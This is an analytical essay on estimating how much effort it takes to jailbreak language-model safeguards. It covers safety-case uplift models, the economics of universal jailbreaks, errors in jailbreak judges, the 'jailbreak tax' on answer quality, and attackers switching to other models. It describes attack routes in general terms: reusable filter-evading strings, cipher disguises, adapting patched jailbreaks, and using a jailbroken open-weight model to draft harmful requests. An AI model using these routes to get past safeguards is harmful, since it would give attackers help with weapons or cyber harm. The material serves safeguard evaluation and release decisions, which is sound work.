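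The study and AISI appear to disagree about whether more capable models are harder to break. When Panfilov and colleagues excluded four early Llama models, a target's exam score accounted for 83% of the variation in its vulnerability. AISI's figure for the competition was about 10%. The two used different exams and attacks, but the attackers' strength may explain much of the difference. In the study, the best targets were far more capable than any attacker. The competition had human attackers, who may still have been as capable as every model.

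The exceptions in the study support AISI's view that investment in safeguards matters. The four early Llama models resisted attackers much stronger than themselves, probably because of heavy safety training. Later Llama models lost that advantage. A developer who relies on a model's intelligence for protection is therefore assuming that attackers are less intelligent, which won't be true of those with access to a comparable model.

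The formula predicts success on single requests within 25 attempts, not the time to a universal jailbreak, so it can't convert a capability gap into hours. But it does show that an estimate in human hours leaves out improvements in attacking models. If targets and attacking models improve at the same pace, the gap between them and the predicted success rate both stay the same. An unaided person would find each new target harder, so the human hours would rise with each release, even though an attacker with a current model would be no worse off.

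A tester can limit this problem by reporting the AI models, tools and computing time the experts used. For example, someone else could estimate the cost of an attack reported as "seven hours with the best public model and 1,000 GPU-hours." If a model did nearly all the work, the human hours might be close to zero, and the useful figure would be the cost of running that model until it succeeded.

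## From an effort figure to a release decision

A developer who learns that an expert needs seven hours to jailbreak its system still has to decide whether that is enough. Someone acting on a whim may give up after an evening, while someone who has spent a year planning an attack can spare a working day. The answer depends on what attackers can spend, how much the model's help is worth to them, and how many are likely to try.

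The simplest check is to compare the cost of a jailbreak with an attacker's budget. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) considers novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. FAR.AI's bound of $14,200 for the strongest models on its leaderboard is less than half of that, so it doesn't show that these novices couldn't afford a universal jailbreak.

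An attacker who is able to jailbreak a model has no reason to if the jailbreak takes three days and finding the same information in a library takes two. The number of attackers also matters, because even a small chance of success adds up over many attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts a year produce one success on average, and 10,000 produce 100.

### From testers' hours to a curve

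Clymer and colleagues combine these considerations in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also proposes safety cases, to show that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low". The hypothetical developer in Clymer's example must show that its assistant adds less than some threshold T to expected annual harm. The case covers novices who follow one path to harm and use the model through the developer's own service. It doesn't cover models with downloadable weights, which are 15 times easier to compromise, according to the summary of Davies' talk.

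Experts first write a set of requests that a real attacker would need answered. Testers then try to get answers, in any order and with any wording. The developer scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the same model without safeguards. Each tester's results give a curve of requests answered against time spent. The developer combines the curves and extends them to estimate E(r), the total time needed to get past the safeguards on r requests. Unlike a work factor, which gives the effort at one target, E(r) gives it for any number of requests.

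The developer measures account bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would have little time left to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, testers keep their accounts, and the developer adds a time penalty whenever it would have banned them. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account despite identity checks, and experts adjust that time for illegal methods the team can't use.

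The argument needs a lower bound on the attacker's time, which testing can't provide for attackers in general. Clymer and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only novices. If the testers are strongly motivated, more skilled than a typical novice and at least as well equipped, a novice should need at least as long as they did. Testers who don't try hard would make the safeguards look stronger than they are, so the developer pays bonuses for success, drops contractors who do much worse than the others, and avoids testers who own shares in the company.

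This reasoning fails once someone more skilled publishes a jailbreak, because a novice can copy it instead of having to find one. The developer therefore keeps testing after release, and the testers may look for jailbreaks on social media or buy them on black markets, as a novice could.

### From the curve to expected harm

The next step is what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, which estimates how much harm the assistant adds. The expected harm per year is:

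R = a × D × (average of p(t) over attackers)

- a is the number of attempts per year.
- D is the expected damage from one success.
- p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time t on it.

The developer calculates R with no assistant, with an unguarded assistant, and with the safeguards in place. The uplift is R with the safeguards minus R with no assistant. The paper's formula for R with no assistant uses the success curve for the unguarded assistant, but this seems to be a misprint, since the definitions include a separate curve for attackers with no assistant.

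The testers' results enter through one equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Q is the number of requests an attacker makes per day when there are no safeguards, so r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, the same progress takes E(r) longer.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose 50 people a year attempt an attack that would cause $100 million of damage. Sixty per cent give up after 90 working days, 30% after 180 and 10% after 540, for an average of 162 days. With no assistant, each 90 days of work gives a 0.1% chance of success. An unguarded assistant raises this to 1%, and attackers send it two requests per eight-hour day. The developer will accept at most $15 million of added harm per year.

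With the unguarded assistant, the average chance of success is 162/90 × 1% = 1.8%, so the expected harm is 50 × $100 million × 1.8% = $90 million. With no assistant it is $9 million.

| Invented case | Expected harm per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | $9 million | – |
| Unguarded assistant | $90 million | $81 million |
| Safeguards cost eight hours on every request | $30 million | $21 million |
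| A five-day search finds a universal jailbreak that keeps working | $87 million | $78 million |
| The developer patches each jailbreak after a day, and the attacker needs five more days to find another | $15 million | $6 million |

In the third row, two requests take one day of ordinary work and two days of evasion, so the work takes three times as long. The added harm is still above the $15 million limit. By the equation, meeting the limit requires a work factor of 11 hours per request. Account bans could make up the difference. If every fourth request led to a ban and each new account took two days to get, the average work factor would rise to 12 hours per request and the added harm would fall to $13.5 million.

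The last two rows involve the same five-day search. An attacker who searches only once loses five days out of 90 or more, so the safeguards prevent almost nothing. If the developer closes each jailbreak after a day, the attacker gets two answers per search and progress takes six times as long. The developer therefore needs to know how long a universal jailbreak would last, as well as how many hours testers needed to find it. Clymer's hypothetical developer updates its models every 24 hours to counter newly discovered jailbreaks. How much this helps depends on whether the developer notices each jailbreak and whether the patch also stops close variants.

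The equation gives the wrong result when safeguards are very strong. In the example, an attacker who needs more than 36 hours per request would do better without the assistant. The equation assumes that attackers keep using the assistant, so their calculated chance of success falls below what it would be without it, and releasing the model appears to reduce crime. Attackers would actually stop using the assistant, and the added harm would be zero.

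### Where expert judgement enters

Only E(r) comes from testing the safeguards, so a developer could measure evasion time very precisely and still be badly wrong about the risk. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage, how long attackers persist and how likely they are to succeed unaided. They also estimate Q and the success curve for the unguarded assistant, using tests of what the model can do. In the example, increasing the number of attempts from 50 to 100 doubles the added harm in the eight-hour case, from $21 million to $42 million, and raises the required work factor from 11 hours to about 18.

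The model also assumes that attempts are independent, that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attack takes, and that attackers gain nothing from extra requests. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false but say that a developer can make all of them conservative. They also warn that too much caution is "crying wolf" and burdens companies unnecessarily. They describe a toy model with highly uncertain parameters but consider it better than no model. That seems right for comparing safeguards, as in the table, where the same guesses apply to every row. Relying on the model is harder to defend when the estimate is close to the limit and the decision to release the language model depends on one guess.

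A release decision also needs a plan for when the effort figure changes. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes all safeguards useless. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the threshold because novices need a long time to complete an attack. The developer promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month, before the risk passes the threshold. A month would be too slow if an attacker could cause the harm within days of getting a jailbreak, and the paper does not solve that case.

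GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* notes that tests before release can inform the conditions of release and the design of the safeguards, as well as the decision to release or withhold the model. If a model's work factor is too low for release to the general public, the developer might still offer it to verified users, since far fewer of them are likely to attempt an attack.

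### Severity scales for single jailbreaks

A developer who receives a report of one jailbreak only has to decide how urgently to fix it. Gleave complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetables and don't guarantee action.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the system is modelled on CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws. It grades a jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how wide its scope is and how easy it is to deploy.

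Anthropic has published an early draft of a similar scale for cybersecurity, developed with outside partners, which shows how such scoring can work. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Four scores are added to give the level:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
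- Breadth is how many different tasks or targets it works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the jailbreak.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever the other scores. Reviewers can raise the final level but can't lower it.

The last two scores account for attacker effort, separating the work of finding a jailbreak from the work of using it. This separation is useful for cases like the universal jailbreak in the earlier example, which took a lot of work to find but almost none to reuse. A public jailbreak gets the full score for discoverability, while one that requires "months of specialist work", or that a trusted reporter keeps secret, gets zero.

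These scales rate single jailbreaks because they are meant for deciding what to fix. A new jailbreak changes a model's work factor only if it takes less effort than every known one. A jailbreak that takes more effort may still need urgent attention if it unlocks more dangerous help, and fixing it would lower the risk without changing the work factor. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* also covers how many models and vendors a jailbreak affects, which a rating of one model can't include.

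A severity score can also fall without any change to the jailbreak or the model. Anthropic's draft gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The capability gain would have been large in December 2021, when the draft assumes no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the gain is zero.

The uplift model works the same way if its "no assistant" case includes rival products. Suppose that, in the invented example, a poorly defended rival already gave attackers a 0.5% chance of success per 90 days. Expected harm would then be $45 million before the developer released anything, and the assistant with eight-hour safeguards would add nothing, because attackers would have a better chance with the rival. This is a sound estimate of what one more release would change, but it means each developer benefits from the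 others' weak safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* concludes that security depends heavily on which model an attacker picks.

### What public trackers report

Most publicly available numbers are success rates. Gray Swan publishes the "chance of a break within one attempt" for 54 models, with separate benchmarks for chemical and biological weapons. On the biological weapons benchmark, the November figures were 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. The attacks come from the company's public competitions, so these figures don't include the time contestants spent inventing the attacks.

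Gray Swan ranks models in the competitions by breaks per attempt, where an attempt is a single message. In the contest of 16 to 27 November 2026, the rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates probably aren't comparable with the percentages from the weapons benchmarks, which include attacks that take several messages.

Another set of competition figures, covering 26 models, comes closer to describing effort. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks, or one for every 36 messages. But only 1,179 participants (26%) broke anything, and they averaged 133 breaks each. The result of an uplift model depends heavily on whether a would-be attacker resembles the successful participants or the rest, and a rate averaged over all messages hides the difference.

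MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, reports a "Resilience Gap", the difference between a model's safety score under normal conditions and its score under attack. A model that falls from 95% to 80% has a gap of 15 points, whether the attacks took minutes or months to develop. A model that gave unsafe answers to everything would have no gap, so the gap is useful only when read together with the normal safety score.

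In the Cisco report *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared single-message attacks with attacks that continue over several messages. The models ranked differently under the two kinds of attack, and they concluded that single-message success rates may be an insufficient basis for security decisions. Testing both ways gives a developer two points on the curve of success against effort, while most trackers publish one.

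### Thresholds in frameworks and law

Many AI companies have published safety frameworks that set out when they will add safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the core components of these frameworks, which include "capability thresholds that trigger additional scrutiny and/or safeguards". None of the components it lists is a minimum number of hours, dollars or attempts that an attack must take. Setting such a minimum would require empirical methods for validating safeguards, and the Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) says that members were still working on these.

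*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that new laws increasingly build on these frameworks, for example by including them in reporting requirements. The best-known numerical thresholds in law count the developer's computing operations, not the attacker's. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies above 10^26. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes FAR.AI's proposed Minimal Standard as a floor built from defences that other developers already use.

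A regulator could require a fixed work factor, such as 100 expert hours per universal jailbreak. That would be easier to check than an estimate of expected harm, but a developer could pass by hiring slow testers. The right number also varies between systems. In the invented example, a five-day search gave almost no protection without patching and more than enough with it. A regulator would do better to set the acceptable harm and have each developer derive and publish the work factor its own system needs, along with the guesses behind it.

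Clymer's hypothetical developer has one rule stated in attacker cost. It buys any jailbreak offered on a black market for less than "a novice actor might conceivably spend". Like Schechter's rising reward for software flaws, the rule relies on a market price instead of a test. The developer can patch the jailbreak after buying it, but the rule doesn't by itself stop a release.

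## Where the comparison with cryptography holds and where it fails

A rating of 128 bits is enough to judge a cipher safe to use without estimating who will attack it or how long they will persist, because nobody can perform 2^128 operations. Those estimates matter a great deal when a jailbreak takes seven expert hours. This part of the difference between the two fields comes from the size of the numbers. The rest comes from how the attacks work, and would remain even if jailbreaks took far more work.

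### The best attack anyone has found

A security level and a measured work factor are both upper bounds on what an attacker needs, because someone may yet find an attack that takes less work. The cryptographic bound deserves more trust, because ciphers change much more slowly than language models. AES has stayed the same since 2001, and public cryptanalysis since then has lowered the security level of AES-128 by only about two bits. By contrast, FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 as OpenAI's latest model in the week of 29 June 2026, and two weeks later it was testing a newer one, GPT-5.6 Sol.

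Published defences for language models also have a poor record. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 of them with adaptive attacks. But AES makes cryptography look more reliable than it is, because AES is a scheme that survived. Newer schemes fail too, as SIKE did after 11 years. A recent jailbreak defence is more like a new candidate cipher, which cryptographers wouldn't trust yet either.

Proofs give ciphers a further advantage. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, lay out the usual argument for AES-CBC-MAC, a scheme that uses AES to detect tampering with messages. Suppose an attacker can perform 2^100 bit operations and see 2^50 blocks of output. After years of failed attacks on AES, cryptographers conjecture that this attacker's advantage in telling AES from a random scrambling is at most 2^−21. A theorem then covers the larger scheme:

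advantage against AES-CBC-MAC ≤ advantage against AES + (blocks seen)² / 2^127

With 2^50 blocks, the last term is 2^100 / 2^127 = 2^−27, so the total is below 2^−20. Theorems like this let cryptanalysts concentrate on AES instead of studying each of the hundreds of schemes built from it. Language model developers have no comparable theorem, so if they add a filter to a well-tested model, they have to test the combination from scratch.

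Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power to learn whether each defence worked, not how much computation it took to break. They accept that a defence can rely on attackers lacking computing power, but distinguish cryptographic hardness from "a few days of GPU time". A thousand L40S processors running at full speed for 24 hours perform about 3 × 10^22 operations, or 2^75. A standard cryptographic security level, 2^128 operations, is about ten quadrillion times more.

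Yet at an assumed $2 per processor-hour, that day of computing costs $48,000, and the novices in Clymer's safety case have less than $30,000. A defence can fall far short of a cryptographer's standard and still stop the attackers a developer worries about, provided each attacker has to do the computing separately.

### One search, many uses

An attacker who finds one AES key by brute force has learned nothing about the next key and has to start again. A universal jailbreak keeps working for little more than the price of sending it. If an attack costs D to find and c to use, and people use it n times, then:

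cost per use = D/n + c

Suppose a universal jailbreak costs $2,000 to find and ten cents per use, while repeated sampling needs no search but takes 210 attempts per answer at a cent each.

| Number of uses | Universal jailbreak, cost per use | Repeated sampling, cost per use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000.10 | $2.10 |
| 100 | $20.10 | $2.10 |
| 1,000 | $2.10 | $2.10 |
| 100,000 | $0.12 | $2.10 |

Repeated sampling is cheaper than the universal jailbreak below 1,000 requests and more expensive above that. The model's work factor per request therefore depends on how many requests the attackers have in total. Someone who copies the jailbreak from a forum pays only the ten cents.

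Attackers share what they learn. Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking techniques. One search can also produce many reusable attacks. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search against Anthropic's filters that produced 135 reusable strings. In a test with 25 harmful biology requests, attacks using these strings got past the filters 92 to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

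Cryptographers call their version of D precomputation. In the 2015 Logjam attack, researchers spent a week on calculations for one 512-bit prime that many servers shared. They could then break an individual connection that used it in about a minute. Spread over 10,000 connections, the week adds about one minute to each.

Bernstein and Lange showed that, under standard assumptions, there are attacks that break AES-128, RSA-3072 and the elliptic curve P-256 in considerably less than 2^128 time. Bernstein's slides on *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* give a time of 2^85 for a 256-bit curve. These attacks don't endanger users, because finding them takes more than 2^128 operations. By the usual trade-off for this kind of attack, the precomputation for P-256 takes about 2^170, so it would save computation over breaking keys one at a time only after about 2^42 keys, or four trillion.

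Standard definitions of security count the work needed to run an attack but not the work needed to find it. Koblitz and Menezes (2013) argue in *Another look at non-uniformity* that it is unnatural to ignore the work of discovery when making claims about practical security. Bernstein and Lange recommend changing the definitions, partly by including the work needed to construct the attack.

If testers ignored the effort of discovering a jailbreak, they would have to give almost every language model a work factor of about one attempt, since some text that jailbreaks it probably exists. Ignoring discovery does little practical harm in cryptography, because nobody has the resources to find the attacks in question. With jailbreaks, discovery can be most of the effort, and many people have the resources for it. Testers should therefore report D and c separately, so that readers can choose their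 own n.

### Attacks on a live service

Someone who has captured an encrypted file can test keys on their own computers, and the file's owner can't slow them down. A hosted language model is more like a login page, where the service controls how fast anyone can guess. NIST's digital identity guidelines cap failed attempts in a row on one account at 100, which gives an attacker at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing a random six-digit PIN. If the attacker steals the service's database, that limit no longer protects the PIN.

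A model with downloadable weights is like the stolen database, but the developer of a hosted model can limit attempts. Suppose the developer in the earlier example closes an account after 20 blocked requests, and a new account costs $5. Each blocked attempt then costs an extra 25 cents, which raises the cost of getting an answer by repeated sampling from $2.10 to about $55. The universal jailbreak still costs ten cents per use if it gets past the filters. It becomes cheaper than repeated sampling after 37 uses instead of 1,000, or after about 73 if bans also double the cost of finding it. Bans therefore work best against attackers who need many attempts for every answer, and they give attackers more reason to look for a reusable jailbreak.

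The password comparison makes the developer's task look easier than it is in one respect. A service can recognise a wrong password with certainty, but a blocked request may be a harmless one from a biology student. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests. A customer who sends 1,000 harmless requests a month will have about one blocked. A business that sends 50,000 will have about 50 blocked and lose its account under the 20-block rule. Developers therefore need a more careful rule than a simple count, and attackers can use the extra attempts it allows.

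Attackers can also practise on a model they control before trying the hosted one. This doesn't always work well, as Ehghaghi and colleagues found when they moved strings from one open model to another.

Developers can also patch a jailbreak, much as a user can change a stolen password. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that the channels for reporting one are poor. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offer researchers a concrete way to do so. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed evidence of a universal jailbreak to the developer of Grok and received only an automated reply. Confidentiality agreements in reward programmes can also leave it unclear whether researchers may warn other companies affected by the same jailbreak. Each delay adds to n, the number of times people can use the attack.

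A patch may also block a jailbreak's exact wording without blocking the idea behind it. FAR.AI's team mostly adapted published jailbreaks instead of copying them, because they expected developers to have blocked the exact text. Timm and colleagues write that the underlying mechanism is what carries over. Finding a second jailbreak after the patch may therefore take much less effort than finding the first, in which case a work factor measured on the first search would overstate how much protection the patch restores.

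A hosted model's safeguards don't have to resist attack for as long as a cipher does. An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them in 20 years, so a cipher needs a large margin against future attacks. A jailbreaker has to get the answer while the model is still in service. If a developer updates its safeguards every month, each version has to last only a month, so a much smaller work factor is acceptable, but only if the next version fixes the vulnerabilities that people have found in the meantime.

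### When success is a judgement

An attacker who tries a key can tell at once whether it works. If they compare one 128-bit block of output with the known answer, a wrong key has about a 2^−128 chance of passing. The judges that decide whether a jailbreak succeeded make mistakes far more often.

FAR.AI's judge wrongly marked 8 of 354 failed answers as successes, a rate of 2.3% (95% interval 1.1% to 4.4%). If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 100 failed attempts is 1 − 0.977^100, or about 90%. Across the 95% interval for the error rate, that chance ranges from 67% to 99%.

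Errors build up like this because one success is enough. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) defines a jailbreak's strength as the average of the judge's scores over several answers, and its success as the highest of those scores. One false positive among 100 answers hardly changes the average, but it can determine the maximum.

The errors may not be independent, though. FAR.AI's judge made five of its eight false positives on chemistry answers and none on the 92 failed cyber answers. In an extreme case, the judge might be wrong 23% of the time on a tenth of the requests and never on the rest. Its average error rate would still be 2.3%, but after 100 attempts per request it would have wrongly passed about 10% of the requests instead of 90%.

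Dependence can also make matters worse, because an attack may change the answers in ways that make the judge misclassify them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a human audit in which leading judges did no better on average than a coin flip under the conditions that attacks create. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* left harmful answers intact and added harmless framing around them, which reversed the verdicts of chat models acting as judges 57–100% of the time. An attack that continues until the judge approves an answer will also tend to find answers that the judge wrongly approves. The judge's average error rate on ordinary answers is a poor estimate of how often this happens.

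Evaluators can address this by confirming apparent successes. They can read every flagged answer, as Hughes and colleagues did for Best-of-N sampling. This is practical when the judge flags only a few answers in a hundred. Adding a second judge with the same 2.3% error rate would cut the chance of a false success in 100 attempts from 90% to about 5%, but only if the two judges make unrelated mistakes. Evaluators can also test a universal jailbreak repeatedly. In FAR.AI's cost formula, the attacker makes 103 confirmation attempts and needs at least 78 successes, while a 2.3% error rate would produce only about two false ones.

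*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* also recommends having people label a sample of answers to measure the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful, and using that to correct the reported success rate. The sample has to come from the same attack, because precision depends on how often the attack works. FAR.AI's judge also missed 23.6% of real successes. With those two error rates, 97% of its flagged answers would be genuine if half of all answers were harmful, but only 25% if 1% were. Human labels need checking too. Reviewers who rechecked 84 answers on which FAR.AI's judge and labellers had disagreed reversed 18 of the human labels.

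### How much a jailbroken answer is worth

With the right key, an attacker gets the exact message. A jailbroken model may give a detailed answer that is wrong, and a novice may be unable to tell. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, in mathematics and biology. They then jailbroke the models and checked the answers. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys:

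tax = (accuracy without safeguards − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy without safeguards

The jailbroken model's accuracy counts only the questions it answered, so refusals don't affect it. If a model gets 80% of questions right normally and 60% when jailbroken, the jailbreak tax is 25%.

Across eight attacks, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. The rewriting attack PAIR had one of the highest taxes, while many-shot jailbreaking largely preserved accuracy. Attacks with similar success rates often had very different taxes. Nikolić and colleagues also found that the tax stayed similarly high for most attacks across Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, so greater ability didn't seem to reduce it.

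Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic found the opposite. They applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed to reason as long as possible. The table gives accuracy without a jailbreak and the average with one, for three of the five sets.

| Questions | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6, longest reasoning |
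|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult science questions | 64.6% → 39.1% | 74.2% → 56.6% | 83.3% → 68.5% | 92.4% → 87.3% |
| Biosecurity knowledge | 82.2% → 55.1% | 86.4% → 77.8% | 88.5% → 82.4% | 89.9% → 87.8% |
| Multi-step cloning problems | 57.6% → 39.7% | 66.7% → 48.4% | 75.8% → 62.7% | 97.0% → 73.2% |

A jailbroken model typically scored about as well as a non-jailbroken model one or two steps lower in the model range. The cloning problems account for most of Opus 4.6's remaining loss. Without them, its average loss would be about 3.5%.

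These figures understate the damage to the weaker models, because a model guessing at random gets a quarter of four-option questions right. If we count only accuracy above 25%, Haiku's loss on the science questions rises from 39% to 64%, and Opus 4.6's from 5.5% to 7.6%. This adjustment makes the benefit of greater ability look larger.

The choice of attacks may explain much of the disagreement. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks used by Zhu and colleagues disguise the request in a cipher, which a more capable model is better at decoding. None of the 28 uses another model to rewrite the question, as the attacks with the highest taxes in the earlier study did. If rewriting loses a detail that the answer depends on, a more capable target can't recover it. Lost details can't be the whole explanation, because one rewriting attack, TAP, cut accuracy on the hardest mathematics problems by more than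 40% despite instructions to leave the question unchanged. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might. Both teams tested GCG, but only Nikolić and colleagues tested rewriting attacks, so the disagreement over those remains unresolved.

A work factor depends less on the average tax than on whether some low-effort attack has a low tax. Both studies found attacks with very low taxes. The strings from the automated search against Anthropic's filters reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%, and strings that evaded the filters better did not reduce it more. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend that safety cases for leading models not rely on jailbreaks making answers much worse. When the attack that takes the least effort has a high tax, the tester should count only correct answers as successes, which will raise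 the work factor.

Long tasks are a partial exception, because small losses at each step compound. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a ten-step task 60% of the time, if every step must be right. If a jailbreak reduces its accuracy on each step by 7.7%, to about 88%, its completion rate falls to 27%. In a preliminary test on open-ended biology tasks, nine jailbreaks reduced the scores of a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training by an average of 40%. One simple disguise reduced them by only 1.7%, however, so an attacker who chose it would have lost very little performance even on these tasks. All of these tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for harmful ones.

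### Switching to another model

To read a message encrypted with AES, an attacker has to break that encryption or steal the message or key from somewhere else. Attacking a different message under a weaker cipher doesn't help. But someone who wants instructions for a weapon can ask any model able to provide them, and Timm and colleagues warn that attackers who fail with one model could "shop around" for another.

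The cost of the harm is therefore a minimum over every route to it:

cost of harm = min over routes of (cost of getting help + cost of the remaining work)

The following hours are invented.

| Route | Hours to get past safeguards | Hours of remaining work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest hosted model | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Weaker hosted model | 1 | 260 | 261 |
| Open-weight model | 0 | 320 | 320 |
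| No model | 0 | 500 | 500 |

The attacker chooses the weaker hosted model. If the developer of the strongest model raises its work factor from 100 hours to 1,000, the attacker still needs 261 hours to cause the harm. If the developer of the weaker model raises its work factor from 1 hour to 100, the attacker needs 300. Better safeguards on the two hosted models can't raise the total above 320 hours, because the attacker would switch to the open-weight model. That limit falls as open-weight models improve. Once the open-weight route takes less than 200 hours, this attacker would choose it even if neither hosted model had any safeguards.

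FAR.AI's testers switched models in this way. They used a jailbroken copy of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to help write hundreds of harmful requests and the checklists for marking the answers. They also used open-weight models to rate the technical requests, because closed models often refused.

Cryptographers use a similar minimum when they rate a system by its weakest part. The system's designer can replace that part, but an AI developer can't fix a rival's safeguards or recall weights that people have already downloaded.

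A model's own work factor matters most when no other model can give the same help. Suppose the strongest model reduces the work remaining after a jailbreak to 50 hours. With a work factor of 100 hours, the attacker needs 150 hours in total and will use this model despite its safeguards. Raising the work factor to 211 hours would bring the total to 261, the same as with the weaker model, and raising it further would give no more protection against this attacker. The developer of the strongest model therefore needs to measure its own safeguards and estimate what its rivals' models can do and how easily people can jailbreak them.
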